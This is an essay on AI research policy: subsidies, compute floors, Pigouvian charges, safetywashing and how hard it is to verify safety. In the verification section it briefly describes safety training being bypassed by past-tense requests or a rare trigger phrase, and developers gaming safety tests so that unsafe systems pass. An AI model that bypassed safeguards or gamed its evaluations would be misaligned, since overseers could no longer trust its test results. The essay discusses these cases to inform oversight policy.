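# Policy instruments for steering AI research when safety and capability knowledge are entangled

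## What steering AI research means and why safety and capability are hard to separate

Steering AI research means influencing which discoveries come first. A government or charitable funder that wants AI systems to become safer faster than they become more powerful can pay for some kinds of work, and a government can also tax other kinds or forbid companies to release a system until they have shown it is safe. Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems do when people misuse them, when they malfunction, or when they act against their developers' intentions. Capability is what a system can do, such as how hard a mathematical problem it can solve or how long a programming job it can finish unaided.

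Safety results and capability results often come out of the same project, and sometimes they are the same result. If they came out of separate projects, steering AI research would be a routine problem of research funding.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea differential technological development in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints his original definition, which is to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Later writers mostly shorten the name to differential technology development. Because relative speed is what matters, a policy that accelerates everything can still meet this goal if it brings protection forward by more than it does the danger.

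Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains why one might try to change the order in which technologies are invented instead of banning the harmful ones. He finds from past attempts at suppression that bans can hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or when hardly anyone wants it, but tend to fail when people can build it cheaply and in secret. The order of invention looks easier to change. For example, a full-scale quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are hurrying to install encryption that can withstand such a machine before anyone has one.

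*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of protective technology, and Sandberg gives examples of each. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a power plant. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing it, as seat belts do. Substitutes provide the same benefit in another way, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels. The approach requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change its timing. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea but keeps both preconditions and the judgement that they sometimes hold.

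The approach requires foresight, which is difficult with AI. Sandberg expects it to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. Nielsen gives examples of technologies that some informed people see as reducing risk and others see as increasing it. A missile shield protects its owner's cities, but it may also tempt the owner to strike first because it weakens retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) early because it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify work on superintelligence as risk reduction.

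Economists have worked out a version of the same policy for climate change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one. In each period, every scientist chooses which input to work on, and each success builds on earlier ones. Without intervention, scientists choose the dirty sector because it starts ahead and has the larger market, and the environment collapses. The best remedy combines a carbon tax to reduce present pollution with a subsidy to move scientists into clean research. Using the tax for both purposes would distort the economy too much. If clean inputs are good enough substitutes for dirty ones, the government can eventually end the intervention because clean technology will have caught up. The policy assumes that the government can tell the two kinds of research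 apart, as it can in the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and co-authors) sorts patents from 80 countries into dirty ones (internal combustion engines) and clean ones (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles), and finds that firms innovate more in clean technology and less in dirty when they face higher fuel prices.

AI research is hard to sort into safety work and capability work because of *entanglement*, where the same research result advances both the safety and the capability of AI systems. A *capability externality* is the gain in general capability that a piece of safety research brings with it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the term in explaining why one state might hesitate to do safety research jointly with another.

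### Three routes to entanglement

A single method can improve both safety and capability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano began to develop in the mid-2010s. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. If people prefer answers that refuse to help with a crime, the model learns to refuse, and the same procedure teaches it to do what users ask when people prefer that, which is a large part of what makes a language model useful.

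The forum post *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that safety and alignment (getting a system to act as people intend) are themselves capabilities, and that they matter more as people use AI for more serious things. Another post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, also argues that safety and capability are probably intertwined, and connects this to interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. Researchers who could see inside a model would find many coincidences and hacks that make it run, and would then be well placed to replace the hacks with something that runs better.

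A safety result can speed up the industry without changing a model's abilities, because it makes wider deployment profitable. Early chatbots often produced offensive replies. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, credits human-feedback training with a crucial part in the launch of ChatGPT, whose rapid adoption helped to set off a heavily funded race towards stronger systems. Bucknall and colleagues similarly warn that developers can repurpose safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. Many potential customers may be waiting for such advances. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption. Research that removes this uncertainty should therefore bring in customers, whose money can pay for the next training run.

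Safety research also depends on capable models. A system that can write code and run experiments can test a safeguard as readily as it can test a way to train a stronger model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automating AI research could accelerate both safety and capabilities, but would do net harm if capabilities advance faster than the safeguards they require. Holding back capabilities therefore also holds back a tool for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that if development goes twice as fast, newer systems replace those at any given level twice as quickly, and safety researchers have half as long to work with them.

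Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models some of these effects mathematically. A laboratory divides its compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems) among capability research, safety research and customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers of the current level. In the cases tested, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless safety work also advances capability. The regulator then does not know how much would have to be given up under a given rule, and so cannot tell which rules are acceptable. The results depend on judgements about risk and on the assumption that this spillover exists, but they suggest that entanglement is a problem for policy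 even where everyone agrees on how much safety research to do.

Safety and capability are more closely linked in some projects than in others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions safety advances that offer minimal competitive edge, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same airlines. Bucknall and colleagues identify verification mechanisms and shared protocols as areas where rival states might safely cooperate. Capability gains do not always help safety. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* notes that a stronger language model is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. A funder would need to know the balance between safety and capability for each project, and could not judge it from the project's title.

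### Why developers do too little on their own

One reason to steer AI research is that developers may not have enough incentive to do safety research on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains that many of the harms fall on third parties, so a developer's costs don't reflect all the harm its product does to society. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the person depicted suffers the psychological and social harm. The developer has even less incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, appears late or is difficult to trace. *Outside harm* here means expected harm to people other than the developer, which the developer does not bear unless policy makes it do so.

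Competition adds to the problem. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that regard AI as a strategic asset face similar pressure. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure whether existing liability law can handle AI, since developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence yet about how well these work over the long run.

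Even if developers paid for every harm they caused, they would still have too little incentive to do exploratory safety research, because it costs a lot up front and much of the benefit goes to others who did not pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the market therefore undersupplies this research, and treats public grants as essential.

Because safety and capability are entangled, the underinvestment in safety research is uneven. Developers have a commercial motive to fund safety work that helps their products sell, which Nielsen calls market-supplied safety, but much less motive to fund safety work that does nothing for the product. The projects that most need outside money will therefore tend to be those with small capability externalities. What companies most willingly do in the name of safety will tend to be work they would have done anyway.

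### What a policy can act on

A *category-based instrument* funds or restricts research according to how people classify it. For example, a subsidy for safety research requires someone to decide which proposals qualify. An *outcome-based instrument* pays, charges or permits according to the safety or harm that results, regardless of how researchers labeled their work. Examples include prizes for demonstrated safety, damages awarded by a court, and the *deployment gate*, a rule that a developer may release or use a system only after showing a stated level of safety. With these instruments, officials don't have to classify research, but they do have to establish the outcome, which is hard while computer scientists cannot offer quantified assurances about how a system will behave.

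A *proxy-based instrument* acts on something measurable that stands in for risk, such as compute or publication. Compute appeals to policymakers because outsiders can detect and count it, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell what sort of research the chips are being used for. A proxy can also become less closely related to the risk over time. Some current rules impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, but Bengio and colleagues observe that developers can now improve a model after training by using more compute when it answers questions.

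The timing of a payment matters as well as its basis. A grant pays before there are results, so researchers without capital can begin, but the funder bears the loss if the work fails. A prize pays only for success, so researchers have to find the money in the meantime and trust the judges. Regulation involves a similar choice of timing. A deployment gate can prevent harm, but the regulator has to forecast what the system would do. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court can look at what happened, but damages do little good if the loss exceeds what the developer owns.

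### A laboratory with three projects

We can use an invented example to compare these instruments on the same numbers. A laboratory can carry out any, all or none of three projects. The projects are independent, so doing one does not change the gains or harms of the others. Gains and harms are in millions of dollars. The figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real laboratories.

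| Project | Private net gain | Change in outside harm | Compute used (units) | Change in safety-test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, a training method | +4 | −1 | 2 | +4 |
| Q, an auditing tool | −2 | −5 | 3 | +2 |
| R, a larger training run | +6 | +7 | 6 | +5 |

Project P combines safety and capability effects. It makes systems behave better, which removes 5 units of outside harm, but it also speeds up capability, which adds 4, for a net reduction of 1. Project Q helps inspectors find faults in finished systems. It prevents a lot of harm but loses money. Project R produces a more powerful model, which earns the most and does the most damage. It also raises the safety-test score the most. This could easily happen in reality, since *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities.

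The value of a project to society is its private gain minus the outside harm it adds. Write *g* for the private gain and *h* for the change in outside harm, and social value is *g* − *h*:

- P: 4 − (−1) = 5
- Q: −2 − (−5) = 3
- R: 6 − 7 = −1

P and Q are therefore the best choice for society, worth 8 together. The laboratory considers only its own gain, so it chooses P and R, which earn it 10 but raise outside harm by 6, leaving society with 4.

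Now suppose the government charges the laboratory 1 for every unit of outside harm it adds and pays it 1 for every unit it removes. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The laboratory's profit on each project becomes *g* − *h*, which is the project's value to society. It makes 5 on P and 3 on Q and would lose 1 on R, so it chooses P and Q out of self-interest, and nobody has to decide whether P is safety research or capability research.

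This result depends on the government paying for reductions in harm. If it charged for added harm but paid nothing for harm removed, the laboratory would drop R but would still lose 2 on Q, and society would get only P. The payment could also take the form of a lower charge. If the laboratory already owed a charge on all the harm its systems were expected to cause, Q would reduce that charge by 5, which is more than the 2 it would otherwise lose.

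The rate also matters, though there is some room for error. Q becomes profitable once the charge exceeds 0.4 per unit of harm, but R remains profitable until the charge reaches about 0.86, so a charge of 0.5 would bring in Q without stopping R. Setting the rate too high does no damage among these three projects, but it would stop a project with a healthy profit and a little harm.

The same charge can work even when people disagree about how bad entanglement is. Nielsen believes that much alignment work has made things worse on balance by speeding up dangerous capabilities. For project P, this would mean that faster capability causes far more than 4 units of harm. If the true figure were 6, P would raise outside harm by 1 but would still be worth doing, with a social value of 3. Above 9, P would be a loss to society, and the charge would make it a loss to the laboratory too. People who accept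 Nielsen's view and people who reject it could support the same charge, as long as they agreed on how to measure the harm.

That condition is hard to meet because expected harm cannot be measured directly, and a government that waited for a catastrophe would impose the charge too late. In practice, it has to base charges, payments and permits on something it can observe, such as a test result, a court's finding, an insurance premium or a count of chips. An instrument works under entanglement to the extent that its effect on the laboratory's choice among P, Q and R is close to that of the charge on harm.

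## Paying for work that is labelled safety research

The simplest way to get more safety research is to set money aside for it. With an earmarked grant, a government or foundation reserves a sum for the field, and a panel chooses among proposals. With a tax credit, developers choose the projects, and the state deducts part of the cost from their tax bills. A minimum compute share requires developers to use at least a stated fraction of their compute for safety research, so it needs no public money. All of these are category-based instruments, so someone has to decide which work counts as safety research.

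### What the current proposals would cover

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and public safety programmes funded by tax benefits reclaimed from unsafe developers. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed their 2025 draft, the research credit would cover alignment research, interpretability, testing against attacks, and staff training in secure design. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel take as their model the US Orphan Drug Tax Credit, which subsidises medicines for diseases too rare to be profitable to treat. But US law defines a rare disease mainly by the number of patients, which an official can check without understanding the drug. Safety research has no such count, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept that its measures are still immature. They would start with broad categories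 of spending that officials can verify, and refine them later.

*AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 percent tax credit. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* explains how a developer would claim it. Eight areas qualify: security, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, safety (robustness and fail-safes), fairness, and human-AI collaboration. The developer must spend more on them than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. In Haykel's illustration, a firm with $40 million of qualifying spending may exempt $10 million of its income from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this saves the firm $2.1 million, about 5 percent of what it spent. To refund a quarter of the spending, the government would have to subtract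 the $10 million from the firm's tax bill instead of its taxable income.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a compute floor for safety research as part of a plan to slow the most advanced AI development. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research. A legal floor would be harder to abandon than a promise. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. According to Haykel, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

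IFP, a US think tank, proposes offering incentives only after automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. The incentives would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to wider deployment or to work that makes models safer and society more resilient.

### The premises of the case for a subsidy

The argument for these policies needs five premises:

1. Developers do less safety research than society needs, because much of the benefit goes to other people.
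2. Extra money would lead to more of it, instead of only raising the profits of those already doing it.
3. Officials can recognise safety research well enough for a useful part of the money to reach it.
4. The additional research removes more outside harm than its capability externality adds.
5. Better-aimed policies, such as a charge on harm, are unavailable or would come too late.

The premise that developers do too little safety work is probably the most secure. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. That ratio doesn't prove the premise, because nobody knows what the right ratio is, and it would shrink a good deal if human-feedback training counted as safety work.

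The premise that nothing better is available is mostly a claim about politics. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that there is little organised support for mandates in the United States, whereas a tax credit imposes no compliance costs and does not require senators to restrict American companies. This may be less true now, since IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Still, a credit is easier to pass than a prohibition because it restricts no one, which also limits its effect. It makes safety research more profitable without making capability research less profitable.

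The other premises depend on how developers respond to the money, and entanglement makes that response hard to control.

### The subsidy applied to the three projects

Suppose the government pays the laboratory 3 for each project that carries the safety label. Q, the auditing tool, would have lost 2 and now earns 1, so the laboratory takes it on. P, the training method, also qualifies, and the laboratory collects 3 for work it had already planned. R, the larger training run, goes ahead with or without a subsidy. If the laboratory can describe R as safety research too, the government's total payment rises from 6 to 9.

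| Projects that receive 3 | Projects carried out | Public cost | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P, R | 0 | 4 |
| Q | P, Q, R | 3 | 7 |
| P, Q | P, Q, R | 6 | 7 |
| P, Q, R | P, Q, R | 9 | 7 |
| P, R | P, R | 6 | 4 |

Social value rises from 4 to 7 in every row where Q is paid, however many other projects are paid too, so the subsidy is still useful when some of it is wasted. The payments are transfers from taxpayers to the laboratory, so they don't appear in the table as a loss to society. But taxes discourage some useful activity. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra 30 cents, a subsidy that pays only for Q leaves a net gain of 2.1, and one that pays for everything leaves 0.3. Enough wasteful payments can therefore eliminate the gain.

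A compute floor fails differently, because its effect depends entirely on how the auditor classifies P, the project that advances both safety and capabilities. The laboratory's original plan uses 2 units of compute for P and 6 for R. If P counts as safety research, the plan already meets a 25 percent floor, and the rule changes nothing. If the auditor refuses to count P, the laboratory has to add Q, which brings the safety share to 3 units out of 11, or 27 percent.

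### Relabelling, drift and safetywashing

*Relabelling* means describing work that would have been done anyway as the kind of work that earns a subsidy. The payment for P rewards relabelling, and nobody needs to lie to get it, because P does reduce harm. Relabelling wastes money but doesn't change what research is done.

Drift affects new work. A developer that wants the subsidy will look for the qualifying project that best suits its business. Suppose the laboratory has staff for only one new project and must choose between Q and a tool that helps customers check a chatbot's answers. Without the subsidy, the tool would lose 1 and remove 1 unit of harm, so its social value is zero. With the subsidy, the tool earns 2 and Q earns 1, so the laboratory builds the tool. Its claim is honest, but the government has paid for the less useful project. A broad category gives developers more such projects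 to choose from. Haykel's list includes research on effective human-AI interaction, which could cover much of what a chatbot company's product designers do.

*Safetywashing* means presenting capability gains as safety progress, which misleads funders about what works. Suppose a fund has 6 to spend and awards it to the projects that raise the safety-test score most. R raises the score by 5, P by 4 and Q by 2, so the money goes to R and P, which the laboratory would have done anyway. Social value stays at 4 (last row of the table), even though the fund can report two successful grants.

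### How closely safety benchmarks followed capability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the models and benchmarks of 2024 to test how often this confusion could arise. To get a single measure of capability, they first took the scores of 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each test to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. The capability scores are *Bw*, where *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and *w* is the list of weights. These capability scores captured about 71 percent of the variation in the table.

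The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 100 percent when the rankings are the same and −100 percent when one reverses the other. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treated a correlation below 40 percent as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a better score indicates | Correlation with capability |
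|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judging model prefers | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
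| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could report safety progress on them just by training a larger model. One of the less obvious safety benchmarks was QuALITY, which researchers had used in experiments on how people might supervise systems that know more than they do.

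The design of a test can matter more than its subject. The Brier score and calibration error both assess how well a model's confidence reflects its chance of being right, but the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy on the same questions. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term, the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. As a model gets closer to answering everything correctly, *p* approaches 1 and the second term approaches 0, so the Brier score improves even if the model's confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

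A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good, as the researchers acknowledge. Funders should also be careful with a strongly negative correlation. On WMDP, the models that scored best were mostly the weakest, and anyone can do well on that test by building a worse model.

The study is also a limited guide to grants. It compares finished models, whereas a funder wants to know what one project would do to one model. A technique could make every model safer by the same amount without changing the ranking. Many of the 26 models came from the same few families, so they provide fewer than 26 independent observations. The researchers advise repeating the measurements as training methods change, and the figures describe models that are now more than two years old.

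### Relabelling under an ordinary research subsidy

*Safetywashing* identifies grant applications as one source of the problem, because researchers have reason to describe capability work in terms that appeal to safety funders, but it does not measure how often they do so. Better evidence comes from ordinary tax breaks for research and development (R&D), where firms have the same motive to relabel their spending and their accounts provide a record of it.

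Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied InnoCom, a programme in which firms that spend more than a set share of their revenue on R&D can qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15 percent, instead of the standard 25 percent after 2008. From 2008 the threshold was 6 percent of sales for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. In tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year, firms of each size clustered just above their own threshold but not above the other two.

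Some of this was real research. To estimate how much, the economists used the fact that Chinese firms report R&D as a type of administrative expense, alongside items such as office equipment and business travel. If a firm relabels a travel bill as research, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. These expenses fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which firms can reach the threshold by doing more research or by relabelling, and estimated that 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabelled. Relabelling may not explain the whole drop, since some firms may have moved money from administration into research, or started counting research they had previously overlooked.

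A credit for AI safety could easily do worse. An auditor can tell a travel bill from a laboratory expense by looking at the invoice. Safety and capability research, however, use the same chips and often the same staff, and even an honest researcher may not know how to divide the cost. But only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so auditors could examine each company closely. Chen and colleagues find that this concentration matters. Where firms can relabel, a threshold may buy real research more cheaply than a credit open to everyone, because the tax authority has fewer claims to check.

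Haykel's rule that spending must exceed the previous year's is meant to avoid subsidising existing work, but it creates another threshold. In the illustration, once a firm exceeds last year's spending, the credit applies to all its qualifying spending, not just the increase. A developer that spent $40 million last year could relabel $1 million of other work as safety research and claim the credit on the whole $41 million. A developer whose entire research budget had doubled could double its safety spending and qualify without changing its priorities. Paying only for the increase would reduce the cost in both cases, though it would still reward the relabelled $1 million.

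### Ways to defend the category

A funder could require applicants to report how closely their safety measure correlates with capability, as *Safetywashing* recommends for all new safety benchmarks. This would have exposed the mistake of the fund that rewarded R for its test score. But the study left out transparency research and the detection of hidden faults because they had no well-established benchmarks. An auditing tool like Q falls in or near those fields, so the rule would be hardest to apply to the kind of work that most needs money. Such a rule is also hard to keep in force. Early research on how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

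Expert panels can consider work that has no benchmark, but they can also be wrong in predictable ways. Ren and his co-authors set out plausible verbal arguments for and against several safety fields and found that such arguments predicted the measured correlations poorly. They also criticize "safety by association", where people accept work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Even a very good panel would struggle to tell whether a company had already planned the project, because the company has no reason to disclose that.

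Auditors with access to the company's records could look for that. They could also check that the chips ran the experiments the company reported, but they couldn't always tell what the experiments were for. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capability research, so it proposes that companies publish the results and code from all work done on the safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use.

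In the example, a publication requirement can separate work that the auditor could not tell apart. Suppose the laboratory faces the 25 percent floor and may count P only if it publishes the method. If it would lose more than 2 in advantage by publishing, it does better to keep P secret and meet the floor with Q, which loses 2. The same holds for R. The laboratory's choice of what to keep private thus reveals which work is commercially valuable.

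Requiring publication helps only if researchers can do good safety work in public. They may avoid testing a company's newest systems if the results would expose its methods, and each exemption from publication gives the company a way to hide capability work. Publication also doesn't stop safety research from advancing capabilities, and it spreads those advances more widely. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that using 25 percent of compute for safety research would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent for capability research. Its plan allows only 5 percent for the latter, so the assumed spillover would double the effective amount of capability research.

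Another defence is to fund only people who have no product to sell, such as academics and non-profit groups. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety organisations. An outside group has no larger training run to relabel, and it would do Q for a grant that covers the loss. Its work can still drift, since academics want publications and further grants. It may also lack the resources the work requires. Haykel directs the credit at leading developers because they have the money, the expertise and the most access to advanced systems. But for research that outsiders can do, this looks like the strongest defence, because it removes the commercial motive instead of trying to detect it.

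### Whether an imperfect category is better than no subsidy

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reasonably reply, according to Narotzki, that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability development, which continues in the meantime. The Chinese evidence gives them some support. Chen and colleagues calculate that, even with about a quarter of reported R&D relabelled, InnoCom breaks even for society if doubling average R&D across the economy raises each firm's productivity by 6.9 percent through the spread of knowledge. Other studies often find larger effects.

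But ordinary research subsidies rarely raise the concern that the extra research will be harmful. In the example, paying for R only wasted money, because the laboratory would have carried it out anyway. Suppose instead that R would lose the laboratory 1 without the subsidy, while still adding 7 units of harm. Without the subsidy, the laboratory does only P, and society gets 5. If all three projects qualify, it does all three, and the loss of 8 on R cancels the gains from P and Q, leaving society with nothing. Subsidizing a harmful project by mistake can therefore do much more damage when the laboratory would not otherwise have done it. If every new project resembled either Q or this version of R, at least 8 in 11 would have to resemble Q for the subsidy to be worth having, even before counting its cost to taxpayers.

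That is a reason to start small and to favour fields where research is unlikely to add capability. It is also a reason to take seriously the part of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's scheme that doesn't depend on the label, under which a developer loses its tax benefits if its system later proves unsafe. With the subsidy of 3, the otherwise unprofitable version of R earns 2. The laboratory would drop it if it thought the chance of having to repay the subsidy was greater than two in three. For the chance to be that high, the tax authority must usually be able to establish when a system has failed and whose system it was.

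## Whether safety can be verified well enough to pay for it

If a funder pays for safer systems instead of for safety research, someone must be able to establish that the systems became safer, but no one has to decide whether project P counts as safety research.

An outcome is *observable* if the people involved can see it, and *verifiable* if a third party, such as a court or a prize jury, can establish it well enough to settle a payment or a permission. Engineers who work with a model every day may know that it cuts corners on long tasks, and the funder may believe them. But if the developer denies it and asks to be paid, the funder needs evidence that would persuade a judge who has never used the model.

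### Four conditions for paying on an outcome

A funder can sensibly promise money for a safety property under four conditions:

1. Someone can specify the property, which means writing down beforehand what would count as having it.
2. Someone can measure it, at a cost that is small next to the payment.
3. Developers cannot cheaply fake it by passing the test without having the property.
4. It will probably hold outside the test, with real users and changing uses.

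*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), which proposes rewarding developers who reach safety targets, gives an example that fails the third condition. If the test looks for certain keywords, developers can train a model to avoid those words while still producing the same unsafe content. An example from Bengio and colleagues fails the fourth condition. Language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

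The third condition is a matter of degree. Suppose a developer can spend 10 to make its system safe or 2 to make it look safe, and a safe system passes the test 90 percent of the time. If a fake passes 10 percent of the time, a payment of a little over 11 is enough to cover the cost of honest work and make it more profitable than faking. If a fake passes half the time, the payment has to exceed 20, and at 80 percent it has to exceed 80. In general, honest work pays better than faking when the payment exceeds (*c* − *f*) / (*a* − *b*), where *c* and *f* are the costs of honest work and of faking, and *a* and *b* are their chances of passing. A funder can make up for a mediocre test by paying more, but not if a fake passes as often as a safe system.

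### The case that verification is the binding constraint

Funders have a reason to prefer outcome-based instruments to subsidies, because these instruments don't require anyone to classify research as safety or capability work, a problem that weakens subsidies. But the main limit may be how well safety can be verified. If so, more money or stronger legal powers would achieve little until third parties can establish more about how safe a system is.

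This argument assumes that a payment can depend only on what a third party can establish, which is true of a contract that a court must enforce. But a foundation can promise to follow the judgement of an expert panel, and developers may trust that promise if the foundation has a record of paying fairly. Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that panels use a lot of expert time and that competitors may learn to please the judges.

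The next premise is that nobody can yet show that the worst harms are absent. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, which often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Funders could start with lesser harms, such as false answers and leaked passwords, which are common, fairly easy to define, and worth reducing. But customers notice many of these faults, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix them.

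The argument also assumes that any proxy the funder uses for safety will become less reliable once money depends on it, as Goodhart's law predicts. Rehse, Valet and Walter are less worried, arguing that imperfect measures of capability were good enough to guide very large investments and that a safety measure combining the efforts of many different attackers should be hard to game. Their comparison with capability seems too generous to safety measures. A customer who buys a model with inflated coding scores soon finds out that it can't code, but third parties harmed by a model may never have dealt with its developer.

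Finally, the argument requires verification to be a bigger obstacle than the others. Even perfect verification wouldn't help researchers who can't afford to wait for a prize, or a developer that can't pay for the damage it caused. Category-based instruments also need verification, because someone has to check how a developer used its safety budget. So the argument is most convincing for rare and severe harms, where the developer has the money to respond but no one can tell whether its response has worked.

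### Why rare failures take so many trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time:

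(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a funder can be confident only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even that rate may be too high. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each asked one question a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 700 failures a week.

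The bound also holds only if the developer takes the test once. A system whose true failure rate equals the bound has a 5 percent chance of passing, which means completing the test without a failure. A developer that submits 20 equally bad versions, each to a fresh test, has a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

Independence is a strong assumption. Testers can write 3,000 templates and generate a thousand variations on each. If the system passes or fails all the variations of a template together, the three million prompts amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in a thousand.

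Attackers cause a worse problem because they choose the inputs. Suppose one prompt in a billion contains a phrase that switches off a safeguard. A test of three million random prompts has about a 0.3 percent chance of including that phrase, so the system would almost certainly pass. Once somebody posts the phrase online, anyone can use it to switch off the safeguard. Some real bypasses are much easier to find. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

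Conditions also change after testing. The developer updates the model or connects it to new tools, and users make requests that the testers didn't anticipate. The trial results then apply to conditions that no longer exist, and running more of the same trials doesn't help.

### Strong pay for the part that gets measured

Paying developers based on a safety test also changes how much they work on what the test misses. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in jobs where some tasks are easier to measure than others. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to spend more time on basic skills and less on creative thinking and other things the tests don't cover.

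In the version of their model that fits this example, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer has a noisy measure of the first and none of the second, and pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. If the worker does some of both, the best rate is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

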